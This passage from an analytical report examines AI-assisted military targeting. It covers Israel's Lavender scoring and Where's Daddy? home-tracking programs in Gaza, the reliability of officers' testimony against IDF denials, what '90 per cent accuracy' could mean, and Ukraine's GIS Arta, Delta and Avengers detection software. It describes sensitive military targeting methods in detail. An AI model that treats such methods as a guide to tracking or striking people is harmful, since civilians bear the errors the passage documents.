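The best-known figure about Lavender depends on this threshold. Four of the sources told Abraham that the program had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. called this the peak and said that the numbers "changed all the time". The Guardian's headline on the same testimony called them "37,000 Hamas targets" (McKernan and Davies, 2024), which would be accurate only if Lavender had identified all of them correctly.

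The figure also doesn't show how many people Israel attacked. One officer, C., said that if a strike fell through there were "another 36,000 waiting", so on his account the army had not yet struck most of the list. The sources disagree about how far down the list the strikes went. One said that everyone Lavender had marked eventually went into the tracking programs, a few weeks into the war. Another, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, according to the investigation as reprinted on the website Transcend.

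### The IDF's description

The IDF told The Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. In a longer statement, the IDF added that staff regularly update and verify the data, and that a person's presence in the database is not enough to identify him as a target.

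Ynet, relaying the New York Times investigation, also describes Lavender as a database, containing the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Six officers told the Times that such databases sometimes held outdated information. There can be both a database and a scoring program, and the name may refer to either or both. But the denial that any such prediction takes place is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, in which a serving officer presented a tool for making such predictions. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no answer, according to its *Gaza* (2024).

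The IDF also say that Lavender is not a list of people "eligible to attack". SpaceWar found it unclear what a spokesman meant by this distinction, given that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. Targeting procedure does distinguish between a candidate and an approved target, but this protects people only if an analyst investigates each candidate, as the IDF's rules require. Abraham's sources said that for junior suspects the check often took seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary that compares the two accounts, observes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets.

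### What 90 per cent accuracy could mean

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that the software was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale.

The 90 per cent figure is best read as precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly, because the sample came from people already marked. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. Reporters have often written of "90 per cent accuracy", which could mean other things. The table compares four readings, using Israel's rough estimate of 30,000 Hamas members among Gaza's 2.3 million people.

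| Meaning of "90 per cent" | Non-members marked | Does it fit 37,000 marked people? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: 90% of marked people are members | 3,700 | Only if Gaza had at least 33,300 members |
| Recall: the software marks 90% of members | 10,000 | Yes, with a precision of 73% |
| It is right about 90% of members and 90% of non-members | 227,000 | No, it would mark about 254,000 people |
| 90% of its verdicts on all residents are correct | Not calculable | No, at least 97% would be correct even if every mark were wrong |

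The last two readings are arithmetically impossible with these numbers, and precision is possible but hard to reconcile with them. Nine-tenths of 37,000 is 33,300, more than the estimated membership of Hamas. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found every, or nearly every, Hamas member in Gaza. More likely, precision had fallen below 90 per cent by the time the list peaked, or the staff who checked the sample counted people outside the armed wings.

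The precision formula from the SKYNET case shows why a figure near 90 per cent isn't absurd. Fighters made up about 1.3 per cent of Gaza's residents, a far larger share than couriers did in Pakistan. If a classifier found half of the fighters and wrongly marked 0.18 per cent of everyone else, the same rate as SKYNET's first random forest, its precision would be about 79 per cent.

A sample of a few hundred people can measure precision fairly well. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the true figure was probably between 86 and 93 per cent, or between about 2,600 and 5,150 errors among 37,000 people. This range accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It assumes that the threshold did not change and that the checkers were right, although they may have relied on the same phone records as the software.

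The threshold reportedly changed later. Suppose the software had marked 20,000 people with a precision of 90 per cent when the staff took their sample, and a lower threshold later added 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent were members. The whole list would then contain 8,800 errors and have a precision of 76 per cent, while officers continued to quote the 90 per cent from the sample. The army would have needed a new sample after every change to keep the figure accurate.

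The errors would also have fallen more heavily on some groups than others. Abraham's sources said Lavender tended to mistakenly mark police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking that the target was male would not have caught the error when Lavender marked a policeman or a militant's brother.

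Several officers defended the reliance on statistics. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That argument is reasonable if the alternative is an angry man's guess, but the army had previously investigated each suspect. Another officer said that a junior militant was not worth the time an investigation takes, and that he was willing to accept the errors. According to Ynet, the IDF told The Washington Post that the tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". It has not published a figure to compare with the 90 per cent.

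Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whether someone is a lawful target. The IDF's stated rule is that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. The sample reportedly tested "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed policemen and clerks. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without a salary, or if he left years ago. The 10 per cent error rate doesn't measure the share of unlawful targets either, because someone outside Hamas may have been fighting. Even a strike on a known fighter must be proportionate.

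### From a name to an address

Lavender identifies people, but a strike also requires a location. Abraham's sources said that the surveillance systems could easily link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. Several programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, then detected when that person entered it.

An officer copied names from the target list into the program, which tracked thousands of people at once. When one of them appeared to arrive home, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. In the first two weeks the programs held several thousand names, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. The lists grew when strikes slowed. One source said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling. In retrospect, he said, it seemed a serious decision for someone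 at his level to make.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm the technical details. On its reading of press reports, the tool follows mobile phones. An alert that a man is at home then rests on several assumptions:

- The phone number in the database is his.
- He is carrying the phone, rather than his wife, his son or a stranger.
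- The phone is in that house, not the one next door.
- He will still be there when the bomb falls.

Human Rights Watch doubts that the location data was accurate enough for targeting. The usual ways to locate a phone are to compare its signals at several cell towers or to obtain its satellite position. Tower data gives only an approximate area, and the war had cut the electricity and damaged the network. Aircraft carrying their own equipment, like the American drones in Afghanistan, may locate phones more precisely than towers can. Nobody has published which method Israel used.

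As in Afghanistan, better equipment would not show who was holding the phone. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one source told Abraham. People lost them, or gave them to friends and relatives. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. The sample of several hundred may not have caught these mistakes, because staff could correctly confirm that a named man belonged to Hamas while the phone number on his file led to somebody else.

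### Between the alert and the bomb

The strike could come hours after the alert, when the target might have moved. One officer said that his team believed a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved with his family to another house, but two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. Three sources told Abraham that they had seen a strike on a home whose intended target turned out to be absent. One officer said that they sometimes checked the location again before a strike, and sometimes decided that a sighting in the last few hours was enough.

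These programs put families at risk even when every assumption behind them was correct. A man is easiest to find at home because he returns there at predictable times, but his wife and children are usually there then too, above all at night. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians, usually women and children. A wrong alert could be worse. If a man left his phone with his wife and went into a tunnel, the phone would still be at home in the evening, and the strike would kill his family but not him.

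In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families, according to UN figures that Abraham cites. This is consistent with many strikes on homes, but the figures do not show which strikes began with a Lavender score or an alert.

### Unguided bombs for junior suspects

The choice of weapon then determined how many of the people in the house were likely to die. Three sources said that the army attacked junior suspects marked by Lavender only with unguided bombs, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," C. said. An unguided bomb usually brought down the whole house. The army would have needed a more expensive weapon to destroy a single floor of a high-rise, so it reportedly bombed junior suspects who lived in low buildings and did not attack those in high-rises.

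The IDF responds that developed militaries routinely use unguided bombs, that aircraft computers make them precise by calculating the release point, and that the clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. US intelligence had estimated that about 45 per cent of the air-delivered munitions used in Gaza by December 2023 were unguided, which would leave a smaller majority than the IDF's wording suggests. Precise release helps a bomb hit the right house but does not protect the people on the other floors.

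According to the sources, the software and the cheap bombs both reduced the resources used on each suspect. Lavender produced far more suspects than officers could investigate, so the officers gave each one little time. Where's Daddy? meant they did not have to watch each house. Commanders did not want to use expensive weapons on the suspects, since most were junior, and a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each suspect removed much of the deliberation about the rest of the household.

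The army also saved time after strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether a target had died and who had died with him. Sources said the army dropped this check for junior suspects, and the air force reported only whether the building had blown up. Officers therefore did not know whether they had killed the suspect or how many civilians they had killed.

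The sources said that by the spring of 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. The method had also become harder to use because most of Gaza's homes were damaged or in ruins, and almost everyone had left the address listed for them in the database.

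## How far the reporting on Gaza can be trusted

Most of the detailed claims about Lavender come from the six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that all six had served during the war and had "first-hand involvement" with using AI to generate targets. They are good witnesses to their own work, including what they saw on the screen and what their superiors told them, but weaker witnesses to the army as a whole. An officer who approves names may not know how the software scores them, and someone who trained the software may not know what happened after it produced a name.

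The number of officers behind each claim also varies. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000 marked people, but the best-known detail, that a check took "20 seconds", comes from one officer describing their own practice (extract in Longreads, 2024).

### Two newspapers, one set of witnesses

The Guardian published the officers' testimony on the same day as +972 Magazine. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper. SiliconANGLE (2024) writes that The Guardian "confirmed the use of the software after also speaking to the sources". Even if Guardian reporters did speak to the officers, both reports rely on the same witnesses. A second newsroom can check that the witnesses exist and that the quotations are accurate, but if an officer misunderstood an order, both outlets would repeat the error.

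As a rough example, suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that witnesses are four times more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80 per cent. A second report from separate witnesses raises it to 94 per cent. A second report from the same witnesses leaves it near 80 per cent, because it mainly rules out misquotation.

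The +972 investigations of the Gospel and Lavender aren't fully independent of each other. Abraham wrote both, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, and readers cannot tell whether any of his sources spoke to him for both.

### Separate investigations and documents

Two American newspapers published their own investigations in the last week of December 2024. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 people, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. The Times also reviewed dozens of military documents, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. A document can show that a commander gave an order even if every witness has a motive to misremember it. The reporters also used strike records compiled by Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor.

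The Times made a narrower claim about Lavender than Abraham, who had described a sweeping approval from the army. Three officers told the Times that in some units "an individual was considered a confirmed militant if he was simply listed on Lavender". The two accounts can be reconciled if Abraham's sources served in such units and assumed that others worked the same way. All of the sources are anonymous, so the Times's three officers may also have been among Abraham's six.

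The Washington Post's investigation supports parts of both the officers' account and the military's. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of it, three people described Lavender's scores, while an Israeli intelligence official said the tools did not make decisions autonomously. The Washington Post also reported that senior commanders disagreed about whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, which suggests that the worry extended beyond a few junior officers.

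Human Rights Watch relied less on witnesses. It used the Unit 8200 officer's February 2023 talk and Yossi Sariel's book, which both predate the controversy. Sariel had listed sharing chat groups and frequently changing phones or addresses as possible grounds for suspicion, and the Post's sources gave the same examples. Those sources may have been describing a program built to his design, or repeating what he had published.

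Human Rights Watch also found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published there by mistake. The data matched press descriptions of a tool for monitoring where civilians were, which is good evidence for that tool but no evidence about Lavender. Human Rights Watch did not explain how it had confirmed that the military uses a program like Where's Daddy?, and it could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or what other intelligence its staff combined with them.

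### The military's denials as evidence

Before the Lavender investigation, Israeli officials were eager to talk about automation. The military acknowledged using the Gospel in the 2021 fighting, along with systems called Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom. In a June 2023 interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024), Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, called AI probably the most radical of all technological revolutions and gave the targets directorate as an example of its use. That November the IDF acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". A month later Brumfiel reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

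After April 2024 the IDF stressed how little the tools did. Its longest statement said that the tools could not pick targets and that an analyst could not rely on them alone. This is compatible with the November wording if an analyst always examines the software's output. But the IDF shifted its emphasis from the software to the analyst when speed began to sound reckless rather than impressive, so neither emphasis is good evidence of how the two divided the work.

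Some of the IDF's denials don't contradict the officers who spoke to Abraham. The IDF called it "completely false" that the systems autonomously select targets, but the officers had said that people approved the targets with little checking. The IDF also described its regulations at length, but these show only what analysts were supposed to do.

One of the IDF's denials does conflict with the testimony. In April 2024 they told The Guardian that they used no AI to predict who is a terrorist. The 2023 talk is strong evidence against this, because the officer gave it before anyone had a reason to attack or defend Lavender. In a longer statement, first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF still call Lavender a database and deny that it selects targets autonomously. They neither repeat nor retract the denial about prediction there, so that broader claim rests on the reply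 to The Guardian.

In a more informative reply to The New York Times, the IDF (2025) wrote that they were "currently unaware" of any unit treating a Lavender listing as confirmation, which would breach their protocols. They suggested that the interviewees might not have known about later checks by commanders, and objected that they could not test the credibility of anonymous sources. The suggestion is plausible, since each person in the organisation sees only part of the process. The objection is less persuasive, because the IDF's own rules require an analyst to examine every target and an authorised officer to approve it. If staff recorded those steps, an inspector could sample the files from October 2023 without knowing who had talked to reporters. The IDF's reply did not mention any such check.

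They also pointed out that only three of the more than 100 people the Times interviewed had made the claim. But most of those people had not helped to select or vet targets, so the low count is only weak evidence against the claim.

The concessions in the IDF's reply are more credible than the denials, because the IDF had no reason to invent them. It accepted that officers could not use some of the measures for estimating casualties during "certain phases of the conflict", but argued that this did not break the law. It also confirmed that its regulations set levels of expected civilian harm above which a more senior commander must approve a strike, but denied that such a level authorises deaths below it. An officer who remembers permission to kill up to 20 civilians and a spokesman who denies it existed may therefore be describing the same rule.

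### Doubts about the testimony, and reasons to believe it

Anonymous sources may have hidden motives. An officer who regrets a strike has some reason to blame the software or his commanders, and one of Abraham's sources did say that the machine "made it easier", according to The Conversation. But the six sources do not seem to have agreed on a story. Some defended the statistics, and they disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. One officer's account did little to excuse him, since he admitted adding 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative.

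The sources also described a tool called Lavender that held data on suspected militants, and the IDF later acknowledged a tool with that name and purpose. This shows that the sources had real access and probably didn't invent their accounts. It doesn't confirm their figures, since someone with access can still repeat a wrong number heard from a colleague.

Practice also changed during the war. According to the Times investigation, the military tightened its procedures from November 2023 and halved the number of civilians whom officers could put at risk in low-priority strikes. A claim that is true of October may therefore not be true of December. Press accounts often left out the dates and described recommendations as decisions. The headline of TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* (2024) is in the present tense and attributes the decision to the software,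 but the article reports that staff treated the output "as if it were a human decision" and that this mattered most early in the war. Readers who reject the headline may wrongly think they have refuted the testimony.

The table sorts the main claims by the kind of support they have.

| Standing | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Officially acknowledged | Analysts use the Gospel and Lavender | IDF statement |
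| Officially acknowledged | Rules for approving strikes changed after 7 October 2023 | IDF response to the Times, reported by Ynet |
| Supported by independent sources | A program scores people on likely membership of an armed group | Abraham's officers, the Post's three sources and the 2023 talk; the IDF denied it |
| Supported by independent sources | A program alerts staff when a marked person enters a location | Abraham's officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed the function |
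| Supported by two investigations, whose witnesses may overlap | Some units treated a Lavender listing as sufficient | Abraham's officers and the Times's three |
| One group of sources | 37,000 people marked, 90 per cent correct in a sample, 20 seconds per check | Abraham's officers |
| Inferred by commentators | The Gospel uses positive-unlabelled learning | Human Rights Watch |
| Inferred by commentators | The speed of AI systems, and doubts about their accuracy, meant more deaths | An analyst quoted by The Jerusalem Post |

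A claim in a lower row may still be true. If the IDF published its sample check of Lavender, the 90 per cent figure would move to the top of the table.

### Elliott's attempt to reconcile the accounts

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, proposed in Opinio Juris in April 2024 that the IDF and the officers were both largely right. On his reading, the IDF describe what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He suggests that after 7 October, software built to help analysts organise intelligence became a way of validating targets with little further thought.

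Elliott's explanation accounts well for the dispute over human review, but less well for the dispute over prediction, because whether Lavender scores people depends on its design. He was guessing from limited information when he wrote that people define the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds matches.

Elliott used the military's announcements to argue that the reviews must have been hasty. The air force had struck 800 targets after 20 hours and 3,600 after 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at any one time, which he thought was too few to review targets properly at that pace. By his figures, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short for a difficult case but far longer than 20 seconds. He also treated the rate of strikes as the rate at which staff nominated targets. But the directorate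 had entered the war with several thousand targets already in its bank, so many of the first 3,600 may have needed only an update. Elliott accepted that staff had probably validated some of them earlier, but argued that they still needed a fresh estimate of the danger to civilians. The pace is reasonable evidence that those estimates were hasty, but it is weak evidence of how officers treated names from Lavender.

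A former US military lawyer named Cox criticized the article in a comment beneath it. He wrote that a lawyer need not review every target, and that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony uncritically. They also disagreed about Fire Factory, an Israeli program for planning strikes. Elliott feared that it combined finding targets with choosing weapons, so that the people keen to strike would also decide what to strike. Cox replied that intelligence and operations staff work together for good reason, and that separating them would increase the danger to civilians. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October, so few of the first strikes could have been urgent enough to justify shortened checks. Elliott also concluded that the tools served a national desire for revenge, but none of this supports that claim about motive.

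### Experts who changed their minds, or did not

The reporting on Lavender made Noah Sylvia doubt his early view that the Gospel had only a modest role. But in July 2024 he still wrote for RUSI that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems, and he qualified his criticism of the IDF with "if true". He was firmer in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025), where he wrote that it was "clear" the IDF were using AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it.

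He still had no access to the systems, and the reference he gave for that sentence was his own 2024 article. He is a specialist who had doubted the more dramatic claims and came to find the testimony credible. But he was responding largely to Abraham's sources, so his change of mind adds no new testimony. His other argument, that the IDF struck too many targets for people to have examined each one thoroughly, has the same weakness as Elliott's.

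Michael Schmitt, a professor of the law of war at West Point, took a more favourable view in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argued that a 20-second look at Lavender's output might be one step in a long series, and that nobody could assess it without knowing what came before and after. He also said that experienced officers often trust their own judgement more than a machine's, though he called reports that some analysts accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling". But Schmitt, too, had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used the tools. His description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function closely follows the military's account, so it cannot corroborate that account.

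### Disclosures about suppliers, and the case at The Hague

Documents that became public in 2025 mostly concern the companies behind the technology. Common Dreams reports that the Washington Post obtained Google documents showing that the Israeli military was still seeking the company's newest AI in November 2024. One employee had asked for access to Gemini so that the IDF could build an assistant for processing documents and audio. Sylvia cites investigations that found Microsoft had supplied cloud storage, engineering help and broad access to GPT-4. These disclosures support the claim that the military used commercial AI widely, but they don't show that any of these products scored a person or nominated a house as a target.

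According to the Post's report, as quoted by Slashdot, South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb. An allegation in court is not a finding, but a court can ask a state for records that reporters cannot obtain. The IDF wrote in January 2025 that it was examining many hundreds of incidents and allegations from the war. For Lavender, the most useful records would be the approval files from October 2023 and the original check of several hundred names.

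## GIS Arta and Delta: targeting software in Ukraine

Ukrainian officials, developers and soldiers discuss their targeting software more openly than the IDF does, and many give their names. They also have a reason to praise it, because its reputation attracts foreign partners and investment. The two most important programs are GIS Arta, which matches artillery to targets, and Delta, a shared map of the battlefield that Ukrainian forces use to direct drones and guns.

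### How GIS Arta assigns a gun

GIS Arta grew out of a ballistic calculator called ArtOS. According to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023), Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught programmer, wrote the calculator in his spare time. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, he removed it from the public app store and the army began giving it to gun crews.

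A fire mission begins when an observer marks an enemy position on a digital map, using a phone, tablet or laptop. The position can also come from a drone, a satellite image, or a radar that locates enemy guns by their fire. The software compares the position with the locations of artillery units that have marked themselves as available, and highlights those within range. It also accounts for ammunition, so it may suggest a mortar for soldiers in the open and a heavier gun for a vehicle. A commander assigns the mission to one or more units, whose crews receive the target data, fire, and drive away before Russian artillery can fire back.

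Suppose the observer marks a truck. A mortar with a range of 7 kilometres is 9 kilometres from it, and two howitzers with a range of 24 kilometres are 15 and 30 kilometres away. Only the nearer howitzer can reach the truck, and a program can work that out from map coordinates and a table of ranges. It can then calculate how to aim the gun from standard ballistic formulas and weather data. None of this requires machine learning. Soldiers call the program "Uber for artillery". Like a taxi app, it matches a request with a nearby provider, but it does not check whether the target is legitimate. If the observer has mistaken a farmer's truck for a military one, GIS Arta will quickly send the crew the wrong target.

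### The claim of one minute instead of twenty

Many accounts say GIS Arta cut artillery response times from 20 minutes to about one. The claim probably comes from a May 2022 report in The Times of London. *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, in The Asia Business Daily, relayed that report along with a comment from one of the program's developers and owners. *Ukraine conflict*, a June 2022 article in a defence magazine, applied the claim only to "some response times" and warned that results vary.

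Other figures came from different people and cover different things. According to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*, a NATO official compared Ukrainian crews with German and Dutch ones. Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…* gives times for Kropyva, a similar Ukrainian app. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave a figure for Delta to Méheut and Konovalova (2026) for their New York Times report, *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*. Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, gave Business Insider a much larger saving in an interview that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted.

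| Source | Software | What the time covers | Before, or elsewhere | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily | GIS Arta | Receiving a location to starting the attack | 20 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| New America | GIS Arta | Acquiring a target to a fire mission | not given | 30–45 seconds at best |
| Euromaidan Press | Ukrainian army software | Preparing a PzH 2000 howitzer to fire | 20 minutes, for German and Dutch forces | 50 seconds |
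| Cooper | Kropyva | Engaging an unplanned target | 3 minutes, implied by a threefold cut | 1 minute |
| Méheut and Konovalova | Delta | Reporting a position to firing the first rounds | at least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| The Lowdown Blog | Delta | Detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike | up to 72 hours | about 2 minutes |

None of these figures seems to come from a published timing test. The baselines range from three minutes to three days because the sources measure from different start and end points, and because Myronenko's 72 hours was the slowest case under the old process.

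The one-minute figure is plausible for passing a target to a gun, but not for the whole sequence from sighting to impact at long range. A 155-millimetre shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, so at that range no shell could land within a minute of anyone seeing the target. RUSI puts Russian targeting cycles at between three and 30 minutes, and regards three as essentially the physical limit.

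The Khartiia officer's estimate is the most useful because it measures the time from a report to a gun firing. It implies that response became at least four times faster, though it comes from only one officer. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented his artillery figure as one for drone strikes. In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence confirmed the old baseline in *What is the kill chain*, saying that a manually coordinated fire mission could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, but it gave no current average.

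### Delta: a map that many units share

Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group, built Delta to solve the same problem of slow communication. In 2014 the group was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. The volunteers had to pass what they saw to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone, so they built a shared digital map. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, told Méheut and Konovalova that NATO financed the work, but that the Ukrainian army largely resisted the map for years and kept using paper and radio.

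After Russia invaded in 2022, Honchar used Delta in Kyiv to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses, and Ukrainian troops struck the weaker points in the Russian advance. That August, the military headquarters deployed the software during the fighting in the south, when it had "barely been tested in battle", according to The Japan Times (2022). The Carnegie Endowment says Ukraine developed its own platform partly because it wanted sovereign control over its command network.

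Selecting a symbol on the map opens a record that can hold the object's position, images, the time of each sighting and the name or handle of whoever reported it. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a Russian howitzer's record, which listed when Ukrainians had first seen the gun, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. With this history, the next crew can avoid wasting a drone on a gun that is already disabled.

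In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with an American assistance mission to Ukraine, explains why Delta saves time. In the US Army, a report usually goes up to a headquarters and an order comes down, and soldiers may retype the same coordinates into several systems. Delta lets a drone crew, an analyst and a strike team work on the same record at the same time. But part of the speed comes from Ukrainian command practice, which lets the local commander who controls an area attack valid targets there without asking a distant headquarters. An army that bought the software but kept its old approval chain would save less time.

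Exercises suggest that the arrangement works well. In Estonia in 2025, ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to an exercise with more than 16,000 troops, and the drone forces notionally eliminated two battalions in a day, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. The specialists also had years of combat experience, so the result doesn't show how much Delta contributed.

In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said he had signed a decree introducing Delta at every level of the armed forces. He called it "the only source for all data exchange", Janes reported. Units still write their own tools. In June 2026 the 7th Rapid Response Corps, in *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026), announced a separate system for coordinating its artillery and monitoring its ammunition.

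### What the hit counts include

Ukraine's published counts of targets hit rose steeply after the decree. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025) reports over 130,000 hits in two months, or about 65,000 a month. In *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), the defence ministry reports 105,798 hits for January 2026 and 200,218 for June.

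These are confirmed drone strikes logged in the system, including hits on people, vehicles and shelters, as well as enemy drones shot down. They do not measure how many targets the software found. Better record-keeping may account for some of the rise, because a module added in early 2026 replaced paper reports on drone missions. Units also have a reason to log every hit, because confirmed hits earn them points to spend on equipment, according to Charter 97 (2026).

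The ministry says the monthly number of hits rose steadily, which implies about 900,000 between January and June. But it counts only 820,000 reports on the results of attacks for the whole past year. The two figures must measure different things, perhaps because one report can cover several hits.

### Automatic detection in drone video

Delta's video module, Vezha, collects live streams from drones and fixed cameras, and a detection program called Avengers scans them for military equipment. The ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* shows that Avengers was already working inside Vezha in September 2024. Some writers date AI detection later, to Shmyhal's announcement. Real Clear Defense (2026), for example, says Kyiv added it in August 2025.

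Andreasen describes an operator watching 30 video feeds. An alert appears beside one of them because Avengers has marked a probable vehicle in another crew's video. The operator reviews the image, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car" or "howitzer", and publishes it to the map in Delta. The local commander can then send a strike crew. The ministry says a human also makes the final decision to attack.

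According to the same ministry explanation, Avengers identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time and analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Andreasen, citing the ministry, specifies that the 70 per cent refers to equipment visible in the processed video, and gives an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. The 70 per cent is therefore a measure of recall, the share of visible equipment that the software finds. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* calls it "70% accuracy for unique units", which may mean that a vehicle counts as found if the software detects it once in several appearances. In that case, the detection rate for a single appearance could be much lower. For example, a detector with an independent one-in-three chance of detecting a vehicle at each appearance would find about 70 per cent of vehicles that appeared three times.

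The ministry has not published Avengers' precision, so outsiders can't tell how many of its alerts are false. They also can't tell how much video it covers. According to the ministry's June figures, Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or over two million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both sets of figures, Avengers analyses less than 5 per cent of them. The most recent count of detections, from 2024, was 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. That would be over 600,000 in a year, so the count must include many repeat sightings.

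Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets. His estimate includes camouflaged targets, while the ministry's 70 per cent figure covers only those visible in video, so a gun hidden so well that nobody labels it would not lower that figure. Matviyuk thought automatic targeting suited large offensives, in which vehicles have to leave cover.

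If a decoy fools both the detector and the operator, the shared map can spread the mistake to many units at once. Andreasen wants American units to train to handle decoys, outdated positions on the map, duplicate reports of one object and hacked accounts. Jamming also limits the system, because Avengers cannot analyse a drone's video if the link fails. New America describes Russian forces jamming communications and the satellite navigation that small drones use.

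Some strike drones carry software that helps them stay on target in the last seconds of flight, when jamming is often worst. A person chooses the target, and the software keeps the camera locked on it if the radio link weakens. Andreasen reports that many experienced pilots still prefer to steer by hand because they hit more often. The tracker can lock onto the wrong part of the scene, and a pilot can see that and correct it.

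### A trench line and a city

Targets are easier to identify on the front line, partly because tanks and howitzers are military objects by nature and are recognizable on camera. Lavender, in Gaza, was used to infer from phone and other records whether a person belonged to an armed group. Few civilian vehicles drive near the trenches, so a much larger share of the vehicles there are military.

In an invented example, a detector marks 70 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian ones. In a strip of land at the front with 80 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, it marks 56 military vehicles and one civilian one, so its precision, the share of marked vehicles that are military, is about 98 per cent. In a city with 80 military vehicles and 9,920 civilian ones, it marks the same number of military vehicles but also 496 civilian ones, and precision falls to about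 10 per cent. The commander at the front worries mostly about the 24 military vehicles the detector missed, while in the city the false marks are the greater danger.

Telling the two armies apart is still difficult. The screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw framed Russian equipment in green and Ukrainian forces in blue, with orange when the two were hard to distinguish. People are even harder to tell apart. One frame turned red for a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. Almost 240,000 of the 820,000 attack reports in Delta concerned personnel. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but a box marked "person" does not identify them. Some civilians also remain near the front, and Matviyuk said his company leaves the final strike command to an operator to avoid hitting them.

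### Palantir's claim to "most of the targeting"

Palantir, which builds the US military's Maven Smart System, also supplies Ukraine. In February 2023 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" (Dastin, 2023, *Ukraine is using Palantir’s software for ‘targeting,’ CEO says*). A company spokesperson said the software helped to target tanks and artillery, among other things. Karp had a commercial interest in the claim, and he did not define "targeting", which could mean anything from sorting satellite images to choosing what to hit.

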